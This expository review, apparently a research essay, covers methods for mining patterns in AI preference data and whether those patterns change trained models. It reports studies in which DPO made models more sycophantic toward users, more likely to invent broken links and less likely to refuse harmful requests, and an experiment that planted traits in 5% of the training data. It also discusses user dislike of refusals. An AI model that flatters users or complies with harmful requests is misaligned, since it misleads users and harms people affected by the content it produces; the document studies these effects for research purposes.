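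Controlling for length can also create an error. Suppose adding a worked example to a response takes 100 words and raises its chance of winning by 6 points, while adding 100 words of explanation raises it by 9. If two responses are equally long and only one has the example, the other must have 100 more words of explanation. In a regression that controls for length, examples will therefore appear to *lower* the win rate by 3 points. A developer who acted on that result would train a model to leave out something readers like.

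The mistake here is to control for a consequence of the feature. Adding an example makes the response longer, so the extra length is part of the example's effect. An analyst can't determine from votes alone whether length is a confound or a consequence, and also needs some knowledge of how the responses came about.

Refusals are usually short because they are refusals, so the length-adjusted −31 points that Movva and colleagues report for LMArena leave out any votes refusals lose by being short. If LMArena voters like longer answers, the total drop from refusing is larger. The regressions adjust for length but not for Markdown-style formatting, which raises the win rate on LMArena by 19 points and differs in 45% of pairs. The estimate for any feature that tends to accompany headings and lists therefore includes some of the effect of formatting.

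### Do annotators dislike sustainability?

In the Community Alignment dataset, a response that emphasises sustainability loses about two in three comparisons with an equally long response that doesn't (−34 points). The feature is active in 13% of well over 100,000 pairs, which puts the effect more than thirty standard errors from zero. This result could easily be misread as showing that the annotators don't care about the environment.

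Movva and colleagues doubt this because 75% of the annotators place themselves at the political centre or on the left. Arithmetic supports their doubt. If those 75% were indifferent and the other 25% always voted against sustainability, sustainability responses would still win 37.5% of votes, a change of only −25 points. Many annotators at the centre or on the left must therefore have voted against these responses too.

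Their explanation is that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another, a beginner, wanted to build a website, and the rejected response recommended a host that runs on renewable energy. This is plausible, because a model asked for four answers with diverse values will have to include some values that have little to do with the question.

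The rest of the feature list shows the same pattern. Emphasising technological solutions is associated with a 19-point drop, community ties with a 20-point drop, and cultural or spiritual reflections with a 25-point drop. The annotators probably don't object to all of these. One annotator even praised a restaurant recommendation for its sustainable ingredients when the topic suited the question.

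Values may still play some part. The effect varies significantly with annotators' politics and country, though the published table gives only p-values, not the direction or size of the differences. The estimated spread between annotators implies that about 10% of them prefer the sustainability response. Formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the dataset's ten strongest features, which almost certainly include this one, all remained significant in the joint regression.

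| Explanation | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The topic was irrelevant | On a prompt about home insulation, mentioning emissions costs nothing or helps |
| Annotators dislike environmental messages | Mentioning emissions loses votes even on that prompt |
| The topic displaced useful advice | Adding a sentence on sustainability to a complete answer costs little, but replacing advice with it costs a lot |
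| The tone was preachy | Presenting the sustainable choice as an option instead of a duty removes most of the loss |

Community Alignment probably can't supply the evidence for the first two rows, so someone would have to write new pairs. When a prompt is about the environment, all four responses are likely to discuss it, so pairs of them don't differ on the feature and drop out of the calculation. Nearly all of the −34 points must come from prompts that didn't mention the environment.

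### Do voters want harmful content?

Movva and colleagues interpret voters' preference against refusals as a sign that many LMArena labels are unsafe. In the pairs where the feature is strongest, one response declines a sexual or otherwise toxic request, the other complies, and voters almost always choose the one that complies. But these pairs are extreme cases. In one published example, the user asks for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model should refuse that request.

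| Explanation | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Voters want harmful content | Refusals lose by more on harmful requests than on harmless ones |
| Voters want whatever they asked for | Refusals lose about equally on both, and by less when someone other than the requester votes |
| The refusals were unwarranted | Refusals lose mainly on harmless requests |
| The refusals were curt or preachy | Refusals that explain themselves or offer partial help lose by less |

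Several user studies suggest that people dislike refusals for reasons unrelated to a taste for toxic material. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a model responded accounted for 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. Direct refusals got the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that an explanation raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, and that participants were more satisfied with hallucinated answers than with refusals.

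The best evidence that refusals themselves drive users away comes from a natural experiment in *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), which compared cases where a model refused a prompt with cases where the same model answered a nearly identical one. The model and the request barely differ between these cases, so they can't explain much of any difference in what users do next. The study covered 15 models. For about half of the models it could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, and for the rest it found no clear effect. The method only works on requests that a model sometimes refuses, so it is a poor guide to requests that models always refuse. Users may also continue without approving of the response. One model's users seemed *more* likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev traced to people retrying the request.

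In a second LMArena finding, responses that avoid sexual or intimate descriptions lose by 14 points. This could reflect a dislike of responses that don't follow instructions, rather than a taste for unsafe content. Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal and the effect didn't change. That rules out a dislike of explicit refusals as the reason, so this finding looks like firmer evidence for a taste for unsafe content than the first. But milder evasions would have stayed in the data, such as responses that leave out an intimate scene the user asked for.

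This finding is also hard to reconcile with another feature on the same list, "produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing", which has an effect of +1 point that is not significant. If voters wanted explicit content, this feature should have a large positive effect. On the earlier estimate of 25,000 pairs, each of the two features is active in roughly 2,000, so the standard error is about two points and chance is unlikely to explain the gap between their effects. At least one of the two features is probably misnamed.

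The developer's next step depends on the explanation. Reversing the voters' labels makes sense if they were rewarding harmful content. But if they were objecting to curt refusals, reversing the labels would teach the model that curt refusals are good, and the developer would do better to write more helpful refusals.

### Why jokes win in one dataset and lose in another

Each dataset has its own SAE, so two features with similar names might not measure the same thing. To compare datasets fairly, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Some features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly prefer an informal tone, while the largest effect on PRISM is a preference against it. A critical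 stance helps a response on Reddit and hurts it on Community Alignment.

Differences in taste may not explain why Reddit users favored jokes and HH-RLHF's annotators disfavored them, because the datasets also differ in who wrote the responses, what the prompts were about and what the judges were supposed to reward. People wrote the Reddit comments, and their jokes may be funnier than a chatbot's. PRISM encouraged its participants to discuss contentious subjects, where almost anyone would dislike a flippant reply. Reddit upvotes usually come from passing readers, who can enjoy a joke without needing the advice it replaced.

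A researcher could test whether taste is responsible by asking both groups to judge the same pairs. If they agreed, the difference would have to come from the texts or the setting. An easier first step is to compare similar prompts, such as requests for relationship advice, across the datasets. Spangher and colleagues built some similar checks into their search. They test whether a mined criterion reflects something outside the text, such as the time of posting, and whether it predicts votes only because it occurs alongside something else. For example, first-person language may be common in a popular genre.

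A second dataset is most informative when it differs from the first in the suspected confound. If lists and length go together in five datasets, finding a preference for lists in all five doesn't show whether judges preferred the lists or the length. Comparing datasets is more informative for refusals, because the datasets differ in what judges were looking for.

| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change |
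| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |

The features are not identical, but the pattern is clear enough. Judges preferred refusals of harmful requests in the two datasets where they were partly assessing safety. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that refusals barely distinguished chosen from rejected responses in its data. The LMArena result therefore reflects LMArena's users and their requests, and a developer shouldn't treat it as a general human preference.

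### Searching within groups

Mixing datasets can hide such reversals, since a feature that helps in one half and hurts in the other may have an average effect of zero. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* adapts an SAE-based search to this problem. The researcher names a covariate, such as topic or time period, and the program looks for features that matter within the groups defined by that covariate. In the paper's motivating example, talk of national parks predicts a US politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, although park policy isn't especially partisan.

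The paper offers two methods. One subtracts each group's average from the features and the outcome, then gives rare groups more weight. The other lets a feature have a different effect in each group by adding the product of the feature z and the covariate C:

score = βz + δC + γ(z × C)

If C is 1 for Reddit and 0 for HH-RLHF, the effect of jokes is β in HH-RLHF and β + γ on Reddit.

In tests on artificial datasets with known differences, the subtraction method did much better than an ordinary search when the groups of interest were rare. It scored 0.53 on F1, a measure of recovery that runs from 0 to 1, while the ordinary search scored 0.23 and an ideal search scored 0.68. The product method scored only 0.21 on these rare groups, but it was the only one to recover differences that reversed between periods.

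The product method is probably more necessary for preference data. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so anything about the prompt that makes both more appealing cancels out. If the program has also randomized the order of the responses, each group's average feature difference is close to zero and its average label is close to one half. Subtracting those averages then changes almost nothing, though the extra weight for rare groups could still help.

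Neither method can find a confound that nobody has named. Both also use the labels, so their findings still need to be confirmed on a held-out half of the data. The product term is also noisy for rare features in small groups, because few pairs have the feature and belong to the group.

### When the data contain no fair comparison

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which a correlation in preference data has a causal meaning. Let L(x; y, y′) be the label a person would give to responses y and y′ for prompt x. Most of these labels don't exist, because each person sees only a few pairs. But we can recover their average from the labels that do exist,

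E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

if three conditions hold. The recorded label must be the one the person would give to that pair. The pairs people see must be unrelated to how they would judge them. And every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing. Since texts hardly ever repeat, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace this last condition with one about combinations of features.

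LMArena violates the second condition because the same person writes the prompt and votes on the responses. Someone who asks for erotica is more likely than most people to prefer the response that supplies it. One example in the paper is a medical expert who asks about niche topics and also likes technical answers.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated the problem with HH-RLHF, using partly synthetic labels. Half of their simulated users judged helpfulness and half judged harmlessness. When all users wrote only prompts that matched their own aim, the three reward models scored just under 55% on the other kind of prompt, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose when users' prompts matched their aims less often. A cleverer model design helped once some prompts didn't match, but no design could make up for comparisons missing from the data.

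Correlated features cause a milder version of this problem. In UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63. Reward models trained on data with a correlation of 0.6 were 67.8% accurate on similar data but 59.7% accurate on data where the correlation was negative. Models trained on uncorrelated data also lost accuracy on the negatively correlated data, falling from 69.3% to 64.5%, so the correlation in the training data explains only about three points of the eight-point drop.

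Controlling for everything at once does not solve the problem. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) point out that a good embedding of a text contains the feature under study, so controlling for the whole embedding leaves no variation in the feature to analyse. A weaker embedding leaves some confounds uncontrolled. Their method removes the feature from the embedding and controls for the rest, which gave more accurate estimates in their simulations.

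### Changing one feature and asking again

The strongest test is to change one feature of a response and collect new votes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for lists, length, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so a general effect of rewriting couldn't explain a preference. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

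The edits confirm the correlation for lists but not for jargon. In a sample of training data for reward models, when only one response had a list, that response won 65.5% of the time, and the association was stronger in the edited pairs. When only one response had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time in the training data, but the association was weaker in the edited pairs, so part of the apparent preference may have come from something else about technical answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people also notice a feature more when it is the only difference between two responses. The results for single features are rough, because with 100 pairs per feature, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1.

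In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between observational and experimental results. Practising lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at different levels of quality. The better document was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so a regression had almost no data for separating the effect of quality from that of length. The lawyers preferred the better document in 64% of the pairs with the smallest length gaps and 66% of those with the largest, which might suggest that length was unimportant.

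The researchers then had the model write a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the better one. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, and the better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the change reversed the effect of length and did nothing else, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 points for length and Q = 7.0 points for everything else. The 95% interval for L runs from 5.7 to 20.5. Yang and colleagues are careful not to call all of L a bias, because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis.

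AI judges make such experiments much cheaper. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) shortened the better response and lengthened the worse one in 291 pairs. The share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 74% for Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically for judging. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

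These rates need a comparison, because any rewrite will change some verdicts in both directions. Across all 12 biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, so its accuracy fell by only about two points. AI judges are also a poor guide to what people like. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

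Edits also have limits. Feldman and colleagues warn that changing one feature of a text tends to disturb others. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a length edit, the longer version also recommends 30 minutes of daily exercise and mentions "muscular fortification", so it adds information and jargon as well as words. Readers could easily like added facts and dislike padding, or the reverse. Some features can't be changed by editing. Turning a refusal into an answer, for example, requires writing a whole new response.

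The new judges may also differ from the old ones. Paid annotators can show whether they prefer a politer refusal, but not why an LMArena user voted against a refusal of their own request. Cost also limits how many patterns a developer can test. An experiment needs about 785 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50%.

### A model may learn the correlation anyway

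For some purposes it doesn't matter whether a feature influenced the annotators, because a model can learn it from the data either way. Bharadwaj and colleagues found evidence of this. Averaged over their five features, having more of a feature correlated with winning at −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. On jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the majority of people in more than half of the edited pairs. Small imbalances in the training data, like the 54.4% for jargon, may have grown into strong preferences, although a reward model could also inherit some of those preferences from the language model it starts from.

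The sustainability pattern therefore matters even if the annotators were only rejecting irrelevant answers. A reward model trained on their labels might still give a good answer about home insulation a lower score for mentioning emissions. But the labels were probably right for the prompts the annotators saw, so reversing them would make the data worse. Adding new pairs in which sustainability is relevant would work better.

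## From a pattern in the data to the behaviour of a trained model

To find out whether a pattern in the labels shapes a model, someone has to change the labels, train again and compare the two models. This takes at least one extra training run per pattern. The experiments below do this or something close to it, and their results differ on how well a mined pattern predicts the effects of training.

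### Reversing the votes on refusals

Movva and colleagues tested LMArena users' tendency to vote against refusals this way. They ranked the pairs by the strength of the refusal feature, reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified data. They then evaluated it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model gets credit for scoring the correct response highest out of four. On the Safety part, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 labels reversed, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores on the other parts stayed within the original model's 95% interval.

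Safety has 450 prompts, so the model went from 40 correct answers to 208. The standard error of the difference is under 3 points, so the choice of test prompts can't explain a 37-point gain. The published error bars don't cover randomness in training, but another random seed is unlikely to move the score that far.

A reward model that neither favoured nor penalised refusals would score about 25%, so the starting score of 8.9% suggests that the model trained on the original votes had learned to penalise them. At least for a reward model, this is good evidence for claim 5 (that a model trained on the data will learn the pattern). Reversing the labels while keeping the responses and the training procedure the same also shows that the labels have a causal effect.

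A rough calculation shows how 1,000 labels could matter so much. If the dataset holds about 25,000 pairs, as estimated earlier, the refusal feature is active in about 4,000, and refusals win roughly 35% of those. Suppose voters rejected the refusal in 90% of the 1,000 strongest cases. Reversing those labels would raise the refusals' win rate across all 4,000 pairs from roughly 35% to about 55%, so the labels would now slightly favour refusals.

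### What the experiment leaves open

A reward model can do well on the Safety part just by ranking every refusal first, so the experiment doesn't show that the retrained model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers could have tested this with XSTest, a collection of safe requests that look unsafe, where a refusal is the wrong answer.

The main text describes no control runs. Reversing 1,000 labels at random would be an obvious control, but by the same arithmetic it would probably raise the refusals' win rate by only about one point, so it would mainly show how much the score varies between training runs.

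A plain refusal classifier would be a more informative control. Movva and colleagues had already used a language model to find explicit refusals, which occur in 8.8% of the dataset, or about 2,200 pairs on the same estimate. They could have reversed 1,000 of those and compared the results. If the classifier worked equally well, the SAE would have been useful for discovering the pattern but unnecessary for fixing it. If it did worse, the feature would contain something its name doesn't describe. The existing experiment can't distinguish these cases because they selected pairs by the feature's numerical value, without using its name.

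A reward model's benchmark results also may not predict how a chat model trained with it will behave. RewardBench 2 records only which response ranks first, whereas the effect of RLHF depends on the size of the reward difference, since training multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β). A chat model also writes its own responses, and some may earn high rewards for reasons that no benchmark item covers. Movva and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF on LMArena data made chat models less safe, so the original pattern probably carries over to chat models, but whether the repair does too is untested.

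They also recalculated LMArena's leaderboard with the reversed labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, enough to turn an even match against an unchanged opponent into a 66% chance of winning, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. These changes show how much the ranking depends on one pattern, but the new ranking isn't necessarily fairer. Reversing votes against refusals will help any model that refuses often, even one that refuses too much.

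### More than 400,000 tests on one dataset

Bhalla and colleagues did train chat models. They searched for patterns in Dolci, a public set of 259,922 preference pairs labelled mostly by heuristics and AI judges rather than human voters. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained it on Dolci with DPO and compared its behaviour before and after.

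Their main search works in four steps.

1. Train an SAE with about 65,000 features on the model's internal activations, and group features that tend to fire together into 814 clusters.
2. Sort the preference pairs into 512 groups by which clusters are active in either response, ignoring which response won.
3. Give each pair a score u for each cluster: the share of the cluster's features that appear only in the chosen response, minus the share that appear only in the rejected one.
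4. Compare the average score inside each group of pairs with the average outside it.

The last step uses Welch's two-sample test, which allows the two samples to have different sizes and spreads:

z = (ū_in − ū_out) / √(s²_in/n_in + s²_out/n_out)

Here ū is the average score, s its standard deviation and n the number of pairs. A large positive z means the labels favour the concept more in this group than elsewhere. Because the grouping doesn't use the labels, the test isn't circular.

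With 512 groups and 814 clusters, there are 416,768 possible tests. If the labels were random, about 21,000 would be significant at the 0.05 level. A Bonferroni correction would require a z-score of about 5.3, but Bhalla and colleagues describe no correction for multiple tests. Instead, they split the pairs into even and odd rows and keep a result if the effect has the same sign in both halves. This is a weak filter, because pure noise would pass it half the time.

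The ranking helps more. By default, the viewer sorts results by the smaller of the two half-sample effects, so a pattern needs a large effect in both halves to rank highly. But small groups are noisier, and the groups range from 28 pairs to 2,025. If all 814 clusters were independent and had no real effect, the top result in the smallest group would still typically reach about 0.5 standard deviations in both halves. In a group of the median size, 401 pairs, it would reach only about 0.14. Small groups can therefore rank highly by chance. The viewer can also sort by z, and a careful user would check that a finding's z passes 5.3.

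Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that Welch's test may overstate the evidence when pairs share a topic, template or source. Splitting the data by row number doesn't fix this, since pairs made from one template can end up in both halves.

### Did the flagged behaviours change?

Across the whole dataset, the predictions closely matched the changes after DPO, with an R² of 0.9. Bhalla and colleagues measured those changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the result applies to requests like those in the training data. A few large shifts can also produce a high R², and formatting is prominent among the patterns the search found. R² doesn't measure how many of the flagged concepts changed as predicted, and the paper doesn't report that number.

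The paper does report on four narrow behaviours that a second search had flagged. This search starts with kinds of prompt and looks for differences between the chosen and rejected responses to them. The researchers wrote 100 test prompts for each behaviour. In three cases they also trained a model on Dolci after filtering out pairs that seemed to teach the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO on filtered data |
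| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 28% |
| Crude fan fiction (average rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 or 3.91, depending on the filter |
| Links that don't work, on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for the user's physics question (rating) | 1.32 | 2.18 | not tried |

All four behaviours increased, which is encouraging. But Bhalla and colleagues selected these as some of the most interesting and egregious results, so four out of four isn't an estimate of the search's success rate. To estimate that, they would need to test a random sample of flagged concepts, along with some concepts that the search predicted would stay the same.

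The last column is less encouraging. If the flagged pairs had caused the behaviour, removing them should have prevented most of the increase. Filtering out every chosen response that contained a link removed 9,732 pairs, 3.75% of the dataset, but prevented only about 15% of the increase in broken links. The other three filters made no clear difference.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that these behaviours are linked to broader ones. For fan fiction, they found a much larger cluster of similar material in the SFT data, so DPO may have been amplifying something the model had already learned. Something similar could explain the links, since a model that learns to write fuller, more helpful-looking answers may also add more references. If so, the search correctly predicted the change in behaviour but misidentified its cause, and deleting the flagged pairs would have removed data without fixing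 most of the problem.

The contrast with LMArena comes partly from the difference between removing labels and reversing them. In the calculation above, removing the 1,000 refusal pairs would leave refusals winning about 43% of the remaining 3,000, so the data would still disfavour them. Reversing a label trains the model in the opposite direction, which makes it a stronger repair but weaker evidence about where the original behaviour came from.

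### Fewer refusals of every kind

The main search also predicted that the model would become less safe, because many of Dolci's chosen responses comply with unsafe requests. Bhalla and colleagues tested this prediction on standard benchmarks, including HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The model refused fewer of these requests after DPO. They report a change in the same direction for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on the Tulu 3 preference data instead of Dolci.

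These models also refused fewer harmless requests, including fewer of the XSTest requests that only look unsafe. Training therefore seems to have made them less likely to refuse requests of any kind, which is bad for harmful requests and good for harmless ones. Some of Dolci's examples fit this reading. In two published pairs, the user asks for a comic story about a character with flatulence, the rejected response is a stock refusal, and the chosen response is the story. Some pairs probably do teach models to comply with unsafe requests, but "Dolci teaches models to refuse less" better describes the measured change.

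The formatting experiments show a similar mismatch between the name of a pattern and what a model learns. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning one of five formatting habits, such as bold type or emojis, and measured the other four. Most methods reduced the others too. Methods based on SAE features were more precise but removed less of the formatting overall. A model trained on these pairs seems to learn a general preference for decorated text, which separate findings about bold type, tables and emojis would not reveal.

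### Traits planted in 5% of the data

In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues knew the cause of the model's behaviour because they had added it to the data themselves. They replaced about 5% of Dolci's preference pairs with new ones in which the chosen response had a trait, such as overconfidence or constant mentions of goblins, and the rejected response was neutral. They also rewrote about 5% of the SFT examples to show the trait. Models trained on this data learned the trait. In the goblin experiment, half of the sampled answers to one set of test questions mentioned goblins.

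Without the SFT step, the preference pairs could teach the trait only with more aggressive training that damaged the model's other abilities. The formula for the best solution explains why, since training multiplies the probability that a response already has. If a model mentions goblins in one answer in a million, a thousandfold increase still gives only one in a thousand. A strong pattern in preference data may have no visible effect on a model that almost never shows the behaviour, while the same pairs could have a large effect on a model that sometimes shows it. Predicting a change in behaviour from a mined pattern therefore requires information about the starting model.

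The researchers then tried four ways to suppress each trait:

- filtering the data
- asking for the trait in the prompt during training, so that the model has less reason to make it a general habit
- pushing the model's activations towards the trait during training, for the same reason
- subtracting a score for the trait from the reward

All the methods reduced the planted traits, though filtering individual words worked less reliably for diffuse traits such as overconfidence. The same methods had much less effect on three of the four natural behaviours, and only the drop in broken links was statistically reliable. This fits the idea that the natural behaviours had several sources. The experiment didn't test whether the search would have found the planted traits, because the researchers identified each trait from separate examples written for that purpose.

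### Equally strong patterns, unequal effects

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports a case where two equally strong patterns in the same votes changed a model's behaviour by different amounts, which suggests that a pattern's strength alone doesn't determine what a model learns. Both patterns were found in 30,847 MultiPref judgments from 227 annotators. The longer response won about 73% of the time when it was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and so did the response with Markdown formatting when only one had it.

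After DPO training on these votes, the average answer grew from 289 to 385 tokens in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and from 310 to 378 tokens in one with 8 billion. The share of answers with Markdown rose from 58.3% to 61.8% in the smaller model, with an uncertainty of about 5 points, and hardly changed in the larger one.

Part of the difference may come from how Ferrara and colleagues measured the two habits. They adjusted the Markdown rate for length, so that shorter answers couldn't lower it, but they didn't adjust length for Markdown. If longer answers use more formatting, some of the increase in formatting would count only as an increase in length. The uncertainty is also large enough that there could be a real increase of several points in the smaller model.

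Still, a second measurement suggests that the models did learn something about formatting. A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward, which one can calculate by comparing its probability for a response with the starting model's. This reward predicted annotators' votes better on pairs that differed in formatting than on pairs that didn't. The advantage was about 7 percentage points in both models, compared with 13 and 9 points for length. The formatting preference appeared in the models' rewards for given answers but barely affected what they wrote. A reward-model benchmark like the one that Movva and colleagues used could therefore detect a learned pattern that users never notice.

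Training can also amplify a preference in the data. Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to responses and simulated annotators who, on average, favoured names associated with women and names associated with Black people. An average annotator choosing between two equally good responses would pick the one with the favoured name about 73% of the time. The smaller model initially used each favoured type of name in about half of its signatures. After DPO, it used them 96% and 99% of the time, respectively. This is possible because the odds of a response grow exponentially with its reward. With β = 0.3, a reward bonus of 1 multiplies the odds by 28, which turns an even split into 97%.

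### Association and intervention inside a model

A related gap exists inside models, where researchers can measure it much more precisely. SAE users often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs. They then intervene on those features, for instance by setting one to zero (ablation) or adding more of it (steering). In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether the first step predicts the results of the second.

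They used four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. One prediction came from a linear probe, which regresses the log-probability of the correct answer on a feature's activation across many prompts and uses the slope to predict the effect of changing the feature. The other came from the model's gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the activations changed slightly:

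predicted effect = average over prompts of (change made to the activations) · (gradient of the output)

Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17–35%. The scoring may explain much of the probe's shortfall below the 50% expected by chance. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts exactly zero when a feature is active only before the last position in the prompt, because it reads only that position. The size of the errors is better evidence of a real gap between the two methods. For steering, the effect calculated from the gradient was typically only 3–5% of what the probe predicted, and in small steering experiments the gradient was almost exactly right.

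Guo and colleagues prove that the probe's error has exactly three parts:

probe's prediction − gradient's prediction = curvature + omitted variables − covariance

Omitted variables are the easiest problem to understand. Suppose two features always have the same value and the model uses only the second. Both correlate perfectly with the output, but changing only the first doesn't change the output.

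The curvature term arises because the probe's slope is measured across different prompts, while an intervention changes the activations on one prompt. If the model's response is curved, the line through several prompts can be much steeper or flatter than the curve at any of them.

The covariance term matters when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, and the model is sensitive to it only on those prompts, with a slope of 1. The average activation is 1 and the average slope is 0.1. Multiplying them predicts that removing the feature causes an average change of −0.1, but the true average change is −1.

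More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, because natural prompts show how a model responds to combinations of activations that occur naturally, and an intervention can create one that never does. Two models could respond the same way to every natural prompt but in opposite ways to the intervention. The gradient avoids this problem because it comes from the model's own calculations, but it describes only small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was very inaccurate in most cases.

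This study concerns how features inside a model affect its answers, so it provides no direct evidence about patterns in preference data. It is relevant to methods that choose an SAE feature by association and then steer with it during training. The omitted-variable example also has a close parallel in preference data. If lists and length always occur together in the training pairs, we can't tell from the labels which of the two a model will learn to favour. We can't use a gradient either, since the model doesn't exist yet. Finding out requires changing the pairs and training a model on them.

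### Predicting the effect without training

Wouldn't it be cheaper to simulate the training? Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a way to do this. They run every training example through the untrained model, average the model's internal activations, and add a multiple of that average to the activations while the model answers test questions:

new activation = ordinary activation + α × average activation over the training data

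They tested this on preferences that a model can learn from training examples that never mention them, such as naming the panda as its favourite animal after training on data with no mention of pandas. Keyword searches and GPT-4o both failed to find these hidden preferences in the datasets, so a tool that mines readable patterns would probably miss them too. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target when asked for a favourite.

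| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two predictions are close, one is in the right direction but far too small, and one is in the wrong direction. The New York result probably has little to do with the hidden preference, because training on ordinary comparison data also reduced the rate, to 0.8%. It still matters to a developer who wants to know what training will do, whatever the reason.

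Even the close predictions are less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α up to 8 and reported the best result. The predicted rate depends heavily on α. In one test with 32 training examples, the predicted rate for Reagan was 18.8% with α = 1, 21.4% with α = 2 and 3.2% with α = 3, since large values make the model produce nonsense. A developer who doesn't already know the true rate has no way to pick the best α. This is another case of post-selection bias, but here the selection is of a method setting instead of a feature.

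The method did no better at ranking risks. On four other datasets, it correctly predicted that training would make the model less safe, but it predicted the most damage from the two datasets that did the least.

These experiments used ordinary training examples, not preference pairs, so the method might do better or worse on preferences. The time saved was modest. On Qwen3-14B the prediction took about 450 seconds on one GPU, compared with 2,519 seconds for the panda training run. When a trial run takes only 42 minutes, a developer is probably better off just training the model. A fast prediction would be more valuable for a very large model, but nobody has yet shown that the method works at that scale.

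### Training that discounts a known pattern

A developer who trusts a mined pattern doesn't have to relabel anything. Ferrara and colleagues change the training objective instead. Ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(u), where u is the implicit reward of the winning response minus that of the losing one. Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) adds a term for an attribute that the developer names:

loss = −log σ(u + θ·d)

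Here d is 1 if only the winner has the attribute, −1 if only the loser has it, and 0 otherwise. The program learns θ, the strength of the annotators' bias, along with the model. This changes how much the model learns from each pair. With θ = 0.8, a pair in which the favoured attribute won starts with a weight of 0.31 instead of the usual 0.5, because bias already explains part of the result. A pair in which the favoured attribute lost starts with a weight of 0.69.

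BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift towards the favoured names, with no loss of quality according to a separate reward model. On MultiPref it removed about half of the increase in length. The right amount is unknown, since longer answers are sometimes better. In the smaller model, the implicit reward's advantage on pairs that differed in length almost disappeared, which suggests the correction was about right there. R-DPO, an older method that penalises length directly, removed more of the increase but left the model preferring the shorter response.

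The votes can't determine how much of a shared preference is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward for the attribute and subtracting it from every annotator's bias doesn't change the predicted votes. "Longer answers are better" and "everyone is biased towards longer answers" therefore fit the data equally well. In the experiments, training started with θ at zero and ended with the model using the attribute about as often as it had before DPO on the planted data. A developer can set a different target, but has to justify it with something other than the votes.

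BA-DPO also corrects only the biases that the developer names. When Ferrara and colleagues named one of the two signature biases, it was only partly corrected, and the other stayed in the model. Suppressing one pattern can also strengthen another. At its published strength, R-DPO cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens, but 70% of them contained Markdown, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO.

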